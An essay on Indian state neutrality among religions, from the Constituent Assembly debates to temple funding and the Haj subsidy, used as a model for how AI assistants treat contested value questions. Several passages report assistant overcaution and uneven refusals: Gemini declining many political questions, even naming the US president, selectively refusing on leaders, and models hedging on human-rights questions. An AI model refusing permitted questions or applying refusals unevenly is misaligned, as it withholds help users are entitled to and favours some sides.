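# Equidistance and abstention: India's state neutrality among religions as a model for AI assistants on contested value questions

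## Two ways of being neutral among religions

Secularism is a principle about how a state should deal with religion. It applies to governments, courts and public schools, not to what citizens or ministers believe, so a devout president can head a secular state as long as its laws don't favour a church. Most defenders of secularism agree that the state should have no official religion and should treat citizens of different faiths as equals, but they disagree about whether it should stay out of religion altogether or deal with every religion in the same way. India is the best-known example of the second approach, and Indians have argued about it in public since the 1940s. Companies that build AI assistants now face a similar choice whenever a user asks about God, abortion or caste.

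### Why India needed a rule

British India became independent in August 1947 as two states, India and Pakistan, whose borders roughly followed the line between Hindu-majority and Muslim-majority districts. The violence of this Partition killed hundreds of thousands of people and drove more than ten million from their homes. In *The Argumentative Indian*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2005) recalls that people who had been broadly tolerant in January 1947 were killing each other as Hindus and Muslims by the summer.

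Pakistan was to be a homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims, but tens of millions of them stayed in India. The 1951 census counted about 84% of Indians as Hindu and about 10% as Muslim. In a democracy, a majority that large could have made the state its own. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, thought this would degrade everyone else even if the majority meant well. Bhargava (2017), in *Nehru against Nehruvians*, quotes him asking whether any group would accept being "looked after" from high above for long. According to the essay *Living Together*, leading nationalists had also offered Muslims protection for their religion and culture in a draft constitution of 1928, and the Indian National Congress, the party that led the independence movement, pledged in its Karachi Resolution of 1931 that an independent state would be neutral towards all religions.

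Caste made it harder for the state to stay out of religion. Hindu society ranked people in hereditary groups, and upper castes kept those at the bottom, whom they treated as untouchable, out of many temples. A state that never intervened in religion would have let this exclusion continue, and by 1948 almost all the provinces had passed laws to open temples to the excluded castes. Tejani, in *Defining Secularism in the Particular*, traces Indian secularism to disputes from 1909 onwards about public representation for caste and religious minorities.

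### What the Constituent Assembly chose between

The Constituent Assembly, which wrote India's constitution between December 1946 and November 1949, had to turn the pledges into law. Its members accepted the need for a secular state but meant different things by "secular", as Shefali Jha shows in *Secularism in the Constituent Assembly Debates, 1946-1950*.

In the view Jha calls "no-concern", faith is a private affair and the state should have no ties with it. Several members also saw this separation as a way to build a nation. G. B. Pant complained that Indians always thought of communities and never of citizens, and Tajamul Husain even proposed banning any name, mark or dress that would reveal a person's religion. Other members wanted the same separation because they held that religion was absolute truth and that a democratic state would demean it by subjecting it to changing majorities.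 Supporters of what Jha calls the "equal-respect" view also began from religious liberty, but they concluded that in a country where religion filled most people's lives, the state should respect all faiths alike rather than keep its distance from them. K. M. Munshi, one of the view's main advocates, thought the American ban on an established religion did not suit Indian conditions.

K. T. Shah proposed an article stating the no-concern view on 3 December 1948. The Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1948) record its wording, which said that the state, being secular, "shall have no concern with any religion, creed or profession of faith". Shah's speech was milder than the article. He did not want the state to neglect institutions and services that religious people ran, and he saw no harm in the state promoting worldly services that benefited everybody, whichever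 community provided them. He ruled out state concern with belief itself and any sign of partiality. No member answered him, and the Assembly immediately voted the article down.

Members gave some of their reasoning three days later, in the debate on freedom of religion (Constituent Assembly *Debates*, 6 December 1948). Lakshmi Kanta Maitra rejected the idea that a secular state could not make the practice of religion a fundamental right. To Maitra, a secular state was one that did not discriminate among people on the ground of religion or favour any faith over others. H. V. Kamath wanted to bar the state from endowing any particular religion while leaving it free to give citizens "spiritual training". Lokanath Misra wanted to leave religious rights out of the constitution, though for reasons very different from Shah's. Misra had taken secularism to mean a state unconcerned with religion,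 and had come to suspect that it was a device for bypassing the country's ancient Hindu culture. So keeping the state out of religion appealed both to people who wanted religion to matter less in public life and to at least one who wanted Hinduism to be treated better.

Jha recounts that on 17 October 1949 the Constituent Assembly voted 68 to 41 against beginning the preamble in the name of God. It also refused to put the word "secular" in the preamble, mainly because the member who proposed it had combined it with a socialist programme.

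### Nehru's phrase and Gandhi's

Indian writers have a name for each policy. *Dharma nirpekshata*, roughly "independence from religion", suggests a state that keeps away from religion, and people usually associate it with Nehru, who was a sceptic. *Sarva dharma samabhava*, "equal respect for all religions", suggests a state that takes part in all religions evenly, and people associate it with Mohandas Gandhi. These names describe the policies well enough, but they are a poor guide to the two men's own views.

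Nehru wrote in 1961 that India's secular state "honours all faiths equally and gives them equal opportunities" (quoted in Jaffrelot's *Misunderstanding Secularism*, 2014), a view very close to *samabhava*. Bhargava argues that the picture of Nehru as a champion of an aloof state came from intellectuals who wrote after his death. On Bhargava's reading, Nehru valued religion as a person's search for a better self but disliked it as an institution with ranks, doctrines and rivals. But he could not want the state to ignore religious institutions, because part of the state's job was to get religious communities to trust one another and cooperate.

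Gandhi asked for equal respect primarily from believers. In *Tolerance, i.e. Equality of Religions-I*, he objects to the word "tolerance" because it may imply that other faiths are inferior, and he asks people to respect those faiths as they do their own. He often spoke differently about the state. Hazama (2017), in *The Paradox of Gandhian Secularism*, describes how Gandhi insisted in the 1940s, especially after Partition, that religion was personal and the state should be wholly secular. Hazama thinks this position grew out of Gandhi's religious ideas about the self. An article in Mainstream Weekly lists nine statements between 1933 and 1947 in which Gandhi defined the secular state by its separation from denominational religion. *Sarva dharma samabhava* is still the usual name for India's policy of taking part evenly, though Gandhi himself might have wanted less state participation than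 the phrase now covers.

### Symmetry and distance

In "Secularism and Its Discontents", an essay in *The Argumentative Indian*, Sen treats the two policies as readings of the same requirement, that the state be separate from any particular religious order. On the broader reading, the state must be equidistant from all religions, so it takes no sides and treats them symmetrically where it has to deal with them. On the stricter reading, it must have no relation with any religion. In the book's opening essay, he calls the first approach "neutrality" between religions and the second "prohibition" of religious associations in state activities, and finds that India has mostly followed the first.

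Sen uses hospitals as an example. A state might refuse money to every hospital with a religious connection, or it might fund all hospitals regardless of religion. Both policies avoid taking sides among religions, though the first looks more secular.

Neutrality and prohibition are compatible. Sen describes the severe view as equidistance that takes the form of complete removal from each religion. Equidistance means that the state treats the faiths alike, while abstention is about how much the state has to do with them at all. A state that has nothing to do with any faith therefore also treats them all alike.

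Some simple notation makes this easier to see. Number the religious traditions in a country from 1 to n, and let e_i be the state's level of engagement with tradition i: the money it gives, say, or the festivals it helps to run. Then:

- **Abstention** means staying out: e_i = 0 for every i.
- **Equidistance** means sameness: e_i = c for every i, where c can be zero or any higher level.
- **Even-handed participation** is equidistance with a high c. The state helps all sides, and helps them alike.
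- **Principled distance** means e_i = f(x_i), where x_i stands for the relevant facts about tradition i and f is one rule for all of them. The results may differ. The term is Bhargava's, and his rule asks whether engaging or holding back better serves religious liberty and equal citizenship.

Abstention is therefore the special case of equidistance in which c = 0. Plain favouritism also makes the e_i differ, but no common rule produces the differences, except one that names the favoured faith.

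Sen calls secularism "incomplete" because the demand for symmetry excludes every policy with unequal engagement but does not fix the level of engagement, c. A government has to choose that level on other grounds, such as cost, public order or what its citizens need.

A single number per tradition also does not distinguish help from interference, and somebody has to decide which traditions to count. Sen once attended a degree ceremony at Dhaka University in Bangladesh that its programme described as secular. It included ten minutes each of readings from Muslim, Hindu, Christian and Buddhist texts, so engagement was equal across those four. Sen remarks that agnostics had to make do with the scepticism in Buddhism. His own version of equidistance counts agnosticism and atheism among the positions a state must treat alike, so the ceremony is an imperfect example of it.

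### Three schools

Suppose three faiths each run a school, with 600, 300 and 100 pupils, and the state has up to 900,000 rupees to spend on the schools. The table shows four policies it might adopt.

| Policy | School A (600 pupils) | School B (300 pupils) | School C (100 pupils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equidistance, equal grant per school | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Equidistance, equal grant per pupil | 540,000 | 270,000 | 90,000 |
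| Principled distance | 0 | 540,000 | 90,000 |

Both middle rows can fairly be called equal treatment, but "the same for everyone" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the unit, such as the school or the pupil. Equal grants per school work out to 3,000 rupees for each child at school C and 500 for each child at school A. If the grants are equal per pupil instead, school C may not be able to pay its teachers.

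The last row applies a made-up rule that pays 900 rupees per pupil to any school that admits children of every caste, and double that where the community has had the least schooling. School A gets nothing because it turns lower-caste children away, while school B gets the double rate because it serves the least-schooled community. The grants are very unequal, but a parent at school A can check that school B would also have got nothing if it had turned the same children away. This doesn't make the rule a good one, and the parent may well think it was written with school A in mind.

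The Assembly faced the real version of this problem on 7 December 1948, when B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, defended a mixture (Constituent Assembly, *Debates*, 1948). Schools that the state paid for entirely would give no religious instruction. Schools that a community ran could teach its faith and still claim state aid, provided they taught it to children of other communities only with the parents' consent. The state could give or withhold such aid, but it could not turn a school away merely because a religious community ran it. In the notation, this left c open and forbade selective refusal, which is almost exactly equidistance as Sen would later define it.

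Ambedkar had several reasons for keeping religious instruction out of the state's own schools. A local board that taught Hinduism because most of its pupils were Hindu would be spending Muslim families' taxes on it. Each faith also claimed to be the only right path, and he feared that teaching these claims side by side would disturb the peace of the school. Finally, a municipal school in Bombay would have Christian, Zoroastrian and Jewish pupils, and Hindus of several persuasions, and he thought it impossible to instruct them all in their own religions. This last argument accepts even-handed participation as a possible ideal but treats it as impractical when there are many religions, so Ambedkar thought a school could treat them equally only by teaching none of them.

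A state does not have to pick one policy for everything it does. The same draft article set the level at zero for teaching but allowed a higher level for grants.

Ambedkar also distinguished religious instruction, by which he meant teaching a dogma as true, from research or study. Maitra was not satisfied, because government Sanskrit colleges taught the Upanishads, which are Hindu scriptures, and explaining a scripture to students did not seem to him to be research. It is similarly difficult for an AI assistant to describe a belief in detail without appearing to recommend it.

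### From states to assistants

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The company that makes the assistant trains the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. How an assistant handles religion therefore depends a good deal on decisions the company makes once, for a very large number of people who do not share a faith. The company resembles the Constituent Assembly in that respect, though perhaps not in many others.

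The notation carries over fairly easily to AI assistants if e_i is how fully the assistant helps side i. Suppose a Catholic asks for a homily against abortion, and a campaigner asks for a speech defending it. An assistant that abstains declines both requests. One that practises even-handed participation writes both texts with equal care. Neither assistant gives a verdict, meaning a statement of which side is right. Giving a verdict is a separate decision, since an assistant could write both texts well and then add that the Catholic is mistaken.

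All this applies only to contested value questions, which are those on which informed people disagree because their values or faiths differ, and not only because they dispute the facts. A rough test is whether the two sides would still disagree if they agreed on all the observable evidence. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, hard to settle but open to evidence. But whether the state may justly execute a murderer is a value question, because two people can accept the same crime figures and still answer it differently. Whether Muhammad was the last prophet also counts as a value question here, even though it sounds factual, because people disagree about it on the basis of faith.

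The distinction matters because equal treatment is the wrong response to a purely factual dispute. An assistant that gave equal weight to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism would misinform its users. A user who asks how old the Earth is should hear that it is about four and a half billion years old, even if the user's church teaches otherwise. Whether scripture should outrank geology is a different question, and that disagreement is about faith. Many requests mix the two kinds of question, and an assistant has to separate them before it can be neutral about any part.

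Developers who want an AI assistant to be neutral on religion and disputed moral questions still have to decide whether it should stay out of them, help every side alike, or follow a common rule that sometimes treats the sides differently. They also have to decide what counts as equal treatment, when unequal treatment is justified, whose account of a tradition the assistant relies on, and whether it ever gives a verdict. India has had to make most of these decisions about religion, in its courts and legislatures, and has made some of them badly.

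## How abstention works, and where it fails to be neutral

The Constituent Assembly voted down K. T. Shah's article without debate, but the idea behind it, separationism, has a long history in other countries. Separationism is modelled on the First Amendment to the US Constitution and holds that the state should neither support religion nor interfere with it. Its defenders think a state that stays out of religion cannot favour one religion over another.

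### The case for staying out

A government that gives nothing to any faith doesn't have to choose between equal grants per school and equal grants per pupil, because both would be zero. The policy is also easy to check, since any grant to a church breaks it.

Separationists add that citizens should not have to pay to spread a faith they reject, and that public money can harm the churches that take it. An official who funds a religious school will want to know what it teaches, and may eventually want to change that. Freedom Forum's *The Establishment Clause* describes separation as protecting religious groups from government interference and government from religious control. Thomas Jefferson's phrase "wall of separation between church and state" comes from an 1802 letter to Baptists in Connecticut, who belonged to a minority church and had good reason to dislike an official one.

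Abstention still requires somebody to decide what counts as religion and which government actions count as support for it. American judges have been arguing about the second question since the 1940s.

### How far the United States fits

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "respecting an establishment of religion" or prohibiting its free exercise, and courts now apply both rules to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *Establishment Clause Limits on Government Support for Religion* (2025) treats the 1947 Supreme Court case *Everson v. Board of Education* as the foundation of the modern law. A New Jersey town was reimbursing parents for their children's bus fares, including fares to Catholic schools, and a taxpayer sued. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that no government may pass laws that "aid one religion, aid all religions, or prefer one religion over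 another". The ban on aid to all religions rules out even-handed participation as well as favouritism. Freedom Forum notes that all nine justices endorsed the wall of separation between church and state, but five of them allowed the town to keep paying the fares.

Boersma (2023) reviews the justices' reasoning in *Neutrality and School Choice*. Black compared the fares to the police officers who protect children on their way to a church school, and thought the amendment was not meant to cut religious schools off from such services. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented because the fares helped the schools reach children with religious teaching. He considered police and fire protection different because they were matters of "common right". Boersma replies that American governments did not run fire services until well into the nineteenth century, so what counts as a common right depends on the period.

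The justices disagreed about what counts as zero support. A town that protects every building from fire except the church is penalising religion, even though it gives the church nothing. So e_i = 0 has to mean "nothing beyond what the state gives everybody", and what the state gives everybody grows as governments take on more work.

For decades the U.S. Supreme Court kept religion out of some public activities and let it into others. It stopped private teachers from giving religious lessons in public schools (1948) and struck down a state's official prayer for the start of the school day (1962). But it upheld a property tax exemption for churches (1970) and prayers at the opening of legislative sessions (1983), largely because both customs were old. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971) the Court tried to state a general test. A law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance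 nor inhibit religion, and it could not excessively entangle government with religion.

Two rulings in 2022 moved the law far from this. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District*, the Court sided with a public school football coach who prayed on the field right after games. The Court said it had "long ago abandoned" the *Lemon* test and told lower courts to rely on historical practices and understandings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court's own reasoning relied less on history than on whether the coach had coerced students into praying.

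*Carson v. Makin* concerned a Maine program that paid for children in some rural districts to attend an approved private school of their parents' choice. From 1981 the state excluded religious schools, because its attorney general feared that paying them breached the First Amendment. In 2022 the Court ruled six to three that the exclusion violated the free exercise of religion. Maine could stop paying for private schools altogether, but if it paid for secular ones, it had to include religious ones.

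Both camps in *Carson* claimed to be neutral, as Boersma points out, but they compared different things. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought a state could fairly decline to pay for any religious teaching, and Maine's policy did treat religions equally, since it paid for none. Chief Justice John Roberts compared religious schools with secular private schools, found that only the secular ones got money, and called this "discrimination against religion". Sen's version of equidistance doesn't clearly support Roberts. Although it counts atheism among the positions that a state must treat alike, a secular school that leaves God out of its chemistry lessons, for example, isn't necessarily teaching atheism.

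Breyer also warned that equal inclusion would be unequal in practice. A faith with too few members to fill a school gets nothing from a scheme that pays for religious schools, so large denominations would take most of the money. He feared this would cause the religious strife the First Amendment was meant to prevent. Boersma replies that Maine had included religious schools for more than seventy years, apparently without a lawsuit over it, and that excluding them led to three court cases even before *Carson*. This shows that exclusion can cause strife too, but the lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than Boersma thinks, because the Supreme Court did not apply the ban on established religion to the states until 1947. For about half of those seventy years, an objector had no federal case to bring.

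Separationists objected to the rulings. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, said the Court had for the first time required a state to fund religious activity through an educational aid programme. *Religious Clause Chaos*, a critical legal essay, describes the two decisions as effectively rewriting this area of law. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, since *Kennedy* did not overrule the older cases and governments still may not give direct financial aid to religious activity. *Everson*'s ban on aiding all religions has weakened most, while the rule against preferring one faith to another remains strong. In 2025 the justices unanimously rejected a Wisconsin tax exemption that depended on whether a charity sought converts or served only its own members, because this favoured some denominations over others.

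As Boersma expected, judges since *Carson* have had to consider what conditions a state may attach to funding for religious schools. Colorado requires the preschools it funds to promise not to discriminate over sexual orientation or gender identity, and Catholic preschools want the funding without making that promise. Walsh (2026), in *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?*, reported in November that the Supreme Court appeared ready to side with the Catholic preschools.

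Texas has moved away from both abstention and equidistance. A 2025 state law requires public schools to display donated posters of the Ten Commandments, and a federal appeals court has ruled that the state can enforce it (Edison, 2026, *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says*). The court ruled on 21 April, and the challengers petitioned the Supreme Court on 17 August (Supreme Court, 2026, *Docket for 26-257*). The justices will probably decide next year whether to hear the case (Schneider, 2026, *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year*). The state's attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, has said he would not defend the law.

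France has a stricter version of separation, called *laïcité*. Under a law of 1905, the republic does not recognise, pay or subsidise any religion. Yet public authorities own most of the churches that stood in 1905 and help maintain them. Most French mosques are newer, so Muslims have had to pay for their own buildings. France also requires some citizens to abstain as the state does. Since 2004 it has banned pupils in public schools from wearing conspicuous religious signs, including headscarves, skullcaps, turbans and large crosses. The ban has affected Muslim girls most, because few Catholics think their faith requires them to wear a large cross.

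### Does staying out help the stronger side?

The French churches illustrate the main objection to abstention, that doing nothing can favour whoever is already ahead. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of several reasons for thinking that nobody can be fully neutral in politics. Its example is a country's neutrality in an international conflict, which often benefits the stronger nation.

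Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a way to test this. It holds that someone who can affect how the parties to a conflict fare is neutral only if they help or hinder each party equally. Suppose one faith has 900,000 rupees to spend on schools and another has 100,000. If the state gives nothing, the richer faith outspends the poorer by nine to one. If the state gives each faith 200,000, the ratio falls to less than four to one. Both policies help the two faiths equally, so both look neutral by Raz's standard, though the poorer faith will certainly prefer the grants.

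So inaction leaves the stronger side in front, but that is different from putting it there. Someone who watches a chess match in silence has not helped the better player. The objection has more force where the state has already shaped the contest. Justice Robert Jackson, another dissenter in *Everson*, remarked that American public schools were more consistent with Protestantism than with Catholic culture. A Catholic family in 1947 therefore paid taxes for schools that suited their neighbours better, and then paid fees for their own. Refusing to fund Catholic schools was abstention only for someone who ignored the public ones. (Jackson, oddly, thought the state should refuse even the bus fares.)

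Philosophers usually distinguish between neutral aims and neutral effects. A policy has neutral aims if the state does not adopt it to favour one way of life over another, and neutral effects if it leaves each side equally better or worse off. The French ban on religious signs may have neutral aims, though many critics doubt it, but its effects are plainly not neutral. Fisher and colleagues think observers cannot establish either kind of neutrality with certainty, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or foresee all the consequences of a decision.

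A separationist can answer that no government could promise neutral effects. Free schooling, cheap contraception and shops that open on Sunday all change which faiths gain members. A state that wanted every faith to do equally well would have to keep supporting the least convincing ones, which would involve it in religion more deeply than any system of grants. In a democracy the stronger side often controls the government, so a state with the power to correct imbalances between faiths may use it to increase them. The Texas posters illustrate this, since their text is sacred to Jews and Christians and the law makes no matching provision for other sacred texts.

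This reply is persuasive where the main danger is the state's own partiality, but it offers little to people whom other citizens oppress, such as the castes that Hindu temples shut out.

 

Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is impossible because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and because anyone who aims at neutrality has already taken a stand for values such as tolerance. Both points are true, but they rule out only neutrality about everything at once. Fisher and colleagues concede that one narrower kind may be possible, in which the state never justifies its policies by calling one way of life superior. They also adopt Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and most of their advice is about how to get closer to neutrality.

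### What an assistant can withhold

An AI assistant can also abstain on contested value questions, but people who ask it to "stay neutral" may mean any of three things. It can refuse the whole topic, for example by declining to discuss abortion. It can discuss the topic but refuse certain tasks, for example by explaining the dispute but not writing a speech for either side. Or it can withhold only its verdict on which side is right and help with everything else.

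| What the assistant withholds | "What does the Catholic Church teach about abortion?" | "Write a speech defending abortion rights." | "Is abortion wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| The task | Explains | Declines, as it would for the other side | Sets out the arguments, with or without a verdict |
| The verdict | Explains | Writes the speech, as it would for the other side | Sets out the arguments and gives no verdict |

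Withholding the topic most closely matches Shah's article. Fisher and colleagues consider refusal fair, safe and easy to understand, but not very useful. They note that it can do harm, for example when members of a minority group are trying to learn their rights. A softer method is avoidance, where the assistant replies with something related. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, it might state the ages of the children who attend them. But if it gives the present share instead, some users will take the figure as a recommendation.

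Withholding the task is open to the objection that abstention favors the stronger side. A large church that can't get a pamphlet from an assistant has staff who will write one, while a congregation of forty people may have nobody, so the same refusal hurts the smaller group more. Withholding the verdict avoids this problem because both groups still get their pamphlets.

An assistant can withhold verdicts too readily, however. Fisher and colleagues tested four models that are now well out of date. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, whereas DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The team also asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a plain answer was best. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet surveyed several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and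 avoided the question in another 16.7%. The declaration's articles include the ban on slavery, on which few people would want a balanced survey of opinion. Small differences between the models mean little, because GPT-4o labelled the answers and human checks on small samples showed only 75% agreement.

### Why withhold the verdict

The best reason for an assistant to keep its verdicts to itself is that conversations with AI can change people's minds. Two large studies from December 2025 measured this effect. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters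 about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

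An assistant that gives the same verdict to millions of people pushes them all the same way. A newspaper columnist may be just as persuasive, but readers can choose among many columnists who disagree with one another. Telling users about an assistant's bias may not be enough to counter its effect, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

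These experiments differ somewhat from the practice in question, because the researchers told their models to argue for a side over several turns of conversation. The effect might be much smaller on a user who asks for an opinion and gets two sentences. The findings count most heavily against an assistant that campaigns without being asked. They also suggest that an assistant could withhold its verdict and still move users through the facts it chose to include, because the models in Lin's study persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence.

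Some assistants have given verdicts freely. The German broadcaster DW quoted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, dismissing the idea that Hinduism was under threat in India as "pure noise from the paranoid". Grok cited the Hindu share of the population, 79.8%, as evidence. The figure is relevant, but people who fear for Hinduism's future are often worried about conversions or the control of temples, and census figures can't establish whether those worries are justified.

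### Selective abstention

In February 2024 an Indian user of X posted the answers that Gemini, Google's assistant, gave when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that Modi had been accused of policies "that some experts have characterised as fascist", according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI in India?*. It cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's party, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities, according to Nover's *A warning from India*. Gemini deflected the same question about Donald Trump and pointed the user to Google Search, and it hedged about Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, calling the matter complex.

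The answer about Modi stopped short of a verdict by reporting what some experts thought, and on its own it might have passed as a cautious summary. It looked partisan in comparison because Gemini had discussed the charge against one leader and held back on the others. This is selective abstention, which means refusing for some sides and engaging for others. In the notation, some of the e_i are zero and others are not, and no common rule explains the difference. Refusing would be neutral if it applied to every side, but when it applies only to some, it protects them.

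Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian internet rules and the criminal code. Days later the government issued an advisory telling companies to get permission before launching "unreliable" AI tools, but it dropped that requirement within two weeks. Experts who spoke to Scroll.in doubted that the minister had a case. Prateek Waghre, who headed the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the internet rules do not mention bias. The lawyer Nikhil Narendran argued that the rule Chandrasekhar cited covers only material from third parties, not a chatbot's own answers. Others pointed out that chatbots answer partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. The one set of screenshots behind the accusation is therefore weak evidence of a settled policy.

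Google dealt with the inequality by refusing more people. In March 2024, shortly before India's general election, it announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer there, and it applied similar limits in other countries that were voting. This kept Gemini equidistant by telling every side almost nothing, with the usual drawback that it also withheld uncontested facts. The news site TechCrunch found in March 2025, after most of those elections were over, that Gemini still declined many political questions and sometimes would not even name the sitting US president.

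A year before the Gemini affair, Indian users had similarly complained that ChatGPT would joke about the Hindu god Krishna but not about Jesus or Muhammad. Swarajya's *Does ChatGPT Have Anti-Hindu Bias?*, an opinion piece in an Indian magazine, quotes ChatGPT's explanation that it was "not programmed to make jokes about religious figures" because such jokes might offend. The writer blamed the Western setting in which developers had built ChatGPT.

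Religion Dispatches' *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect* describes a scholar's attempt to check the complaint. ChatGPT did joke about Krishna, Vishnu and Shiva but refused to joke about Jesus, Allah and Muhammad. However, its refusals did not divide neatly between Hindu and non-Hindu subjects. It also joked about Buddha, Zeus and the West African trickster Anansi, and it refused, on religious grounds, to joke about Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu saint. It was willing to joke about baptism and about Fatima, whom it recognised as Muslim. The scholar's best guess was that ChatGPT was grouping Hindu gods with mythical figures, which its rule about religion did not cover.

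If that guess is right, the rule was even-handed, and the bias came from deciding what counts as a religion. The author thought that if jokes about Jesus were off limits, jokes about Buddha should be too. An assistant that joked about both would be equally consistent, and a Hindu user who disliked the original answers might object less to either remedy than to the unequal treatment.

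## How the Indian state takes part in religion

American judges start from a ban on state aid to religion and argue about its exceptions, but India's constitution contains no such ban. It prohibits a few specific kinds of favouritism and leaves governments free to do much else. One article requires two states to pay for the upkeep of Hindu temples.

### What the constitution forbids and allows

The Constitution's broadest limits on the state concern people more than religions. Article 14 promises everyone equality before the law. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate against a citizen only on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, and Article 16 applies much the same rule to government jobs. A ministry that hires a clerk because she is Hindu breaks these rules, but one that provides buses to a Hindu festival doesn't obviously break them if it would do the same for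 a Muslim festival.

Article 25 gives everyone freedom of conscience and the right to profess, practise and propagate a religion, subject to public order, morality, health and other people's fundamental rights. Article 26 lets each denomination set up institutions, manage its own religious affairs and own property. Both articles separate religion from the worldly business attached to it. Chandrachud (2024), in *Anjum Kadari & Anr. Versus Union of India & Ors*, a Supreme Court judgment on Islamic schools, explained that no legislature can take away a denomination's control of its religious affairs, but that it can regulate how the denomination looks after its property. A government may therefore audit a temple's accounts but may not choose its prayers. (It may also legislate for social reform, which accounts for much of India's unequal treatment of religions.)

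Article 27 comes closest to the American rule. It bars the state from compelling anyone to pay a tax whose proceeds are specifically set aside for promoting or maintaining a particular religion. This is much narrower than Justice Black's formula in *Everson*. A temple tax would breach Article 27, but the article's wording does not mention grants to every faith from general revenue.

Article 28's rule on religious instruction in schools depends on who pays for the school and who founded it. Concordat Watch reproduces the clauses on which the second and third rows of this table are based.

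| Kind of school | Religious instruction | Teaching about religions |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly state-funded | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Run by the state, but founded under a trust that requires religious instruction | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recognised or aided by the state | Allowed, but no pupil has to attend without consent (a guardian's, for a minor) | Allowed |

Under Articles 29 and 30, religious and linguistic minorities may establish and run schools of their choice, and a government that gives grants to schools may not deny one to a school because a minority manages it. In return, a school that takes state money may not refuse a citizen a place only because of religion, race, caste or language. This arrangement is close to the one Ambedkar defended in December 1948.

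These articles give nobody a right to state recognition or money, but they limit the conditions a government can attach. The Supreme Court advised in 1958 that a state could insist on competent teachers and healthy buildings, but could not set terms for recognition that amounted to giving up the right to run the school. In 1990 the Court applied this to Bihar, where a state board could dissolve a madrasa's managing committee for ignoring its directions. The judges accepted that the board could supervise Islamic schools but struck down its power to take over their management.

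### Temples

Many Hindu temples own land and receive large donations, and several state governments supervise them through departments that inspect their accounts and appoint some of their managers. Orissa charged religious endowments a yearly contribution towards this work. In 1954 the Supreme Court of India ruled that the charge was a fee, not a tax, and that it did not breach Article 27 because its purpose was to ensure that religious trusts were properly administered, not to foster Hinduism.

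The ruling makes purpose the test of state involvement, so officials can be closely involved in a temple's affairs without this counting as state promotion of a religion. Campaigners who want to "free the temples" object that officials supervise Hindu temples more closely than other faiths' places of worship. A July 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *Constitutional need for regulation of temples*, defends the regulation on the ground that the constitution protects individual conscience but also permits laws for social reform.

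Article 290A, which Parliament added in 1956, goes beyond supervision by requiring two states to fund temples. Kerala must pay 4.65 million rupees a year to a fund for temples in the former princely state of Travancore. Tamil Nadu must pay 1.35 million a year for temples in the territory it received from Travancore-Cochin in 1956. The constitution does not require similar payments to mosques or churches.

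The payments can count as compensation, even though they look like favouritism, because Travancore's rulers had taken over a great deal of temple land in the nineteenth century and had contributed to the temples' upkeep ever since. If a state owes something to only one faith, it is not being partial when it pays only that faith. This argument depends on someone having checked what the state took from other faiths. The sums in the article have not changed since 1956, and they have lost most of their value to inflation.

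### The Haj subsidy

Muslims who are able have a duty to make the Haj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, once in their lives. For years the Indian government paid part of the air fare. According to Newslaundry (2018), the cost rose from about 105 million rupees in 1994 to 8.4 billion in 2012. Preneet Kaur, a junior foreign minister, told Parliament that the subsidy was 6.85 billion rupees for 170,362 pilgrims in 2011, or about 40,000 rupees each.

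In *Prafull Goradia vs Union Of India* (2011), the Supreme Court of India ruled against Goradia, a Hindu taxpayer who objected that part of his taxes paid for a pilgrimage only Muslims make. The two judges read Article 27 broadly and thought spending from general taxation could also breach it if a substantial part of any one tax went to a single religion. But their example of a substantial part was a quarter of all the income tax collected in India, and a government could spend very unequally on religion for decades without coming near that.

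Goradia also alleged discrimination, but the judges answered that governments spent money on other faiths as well. They mentioned the Hindu pilgrimage to Mansarovar in Tibet, visits by Hindus and Sikhs to shrines in Pakistan, and the Kumbh Mela, an enormous Hindu bathing festival. The central government had also said that it was not averse to supporting any community's pilgrimage.

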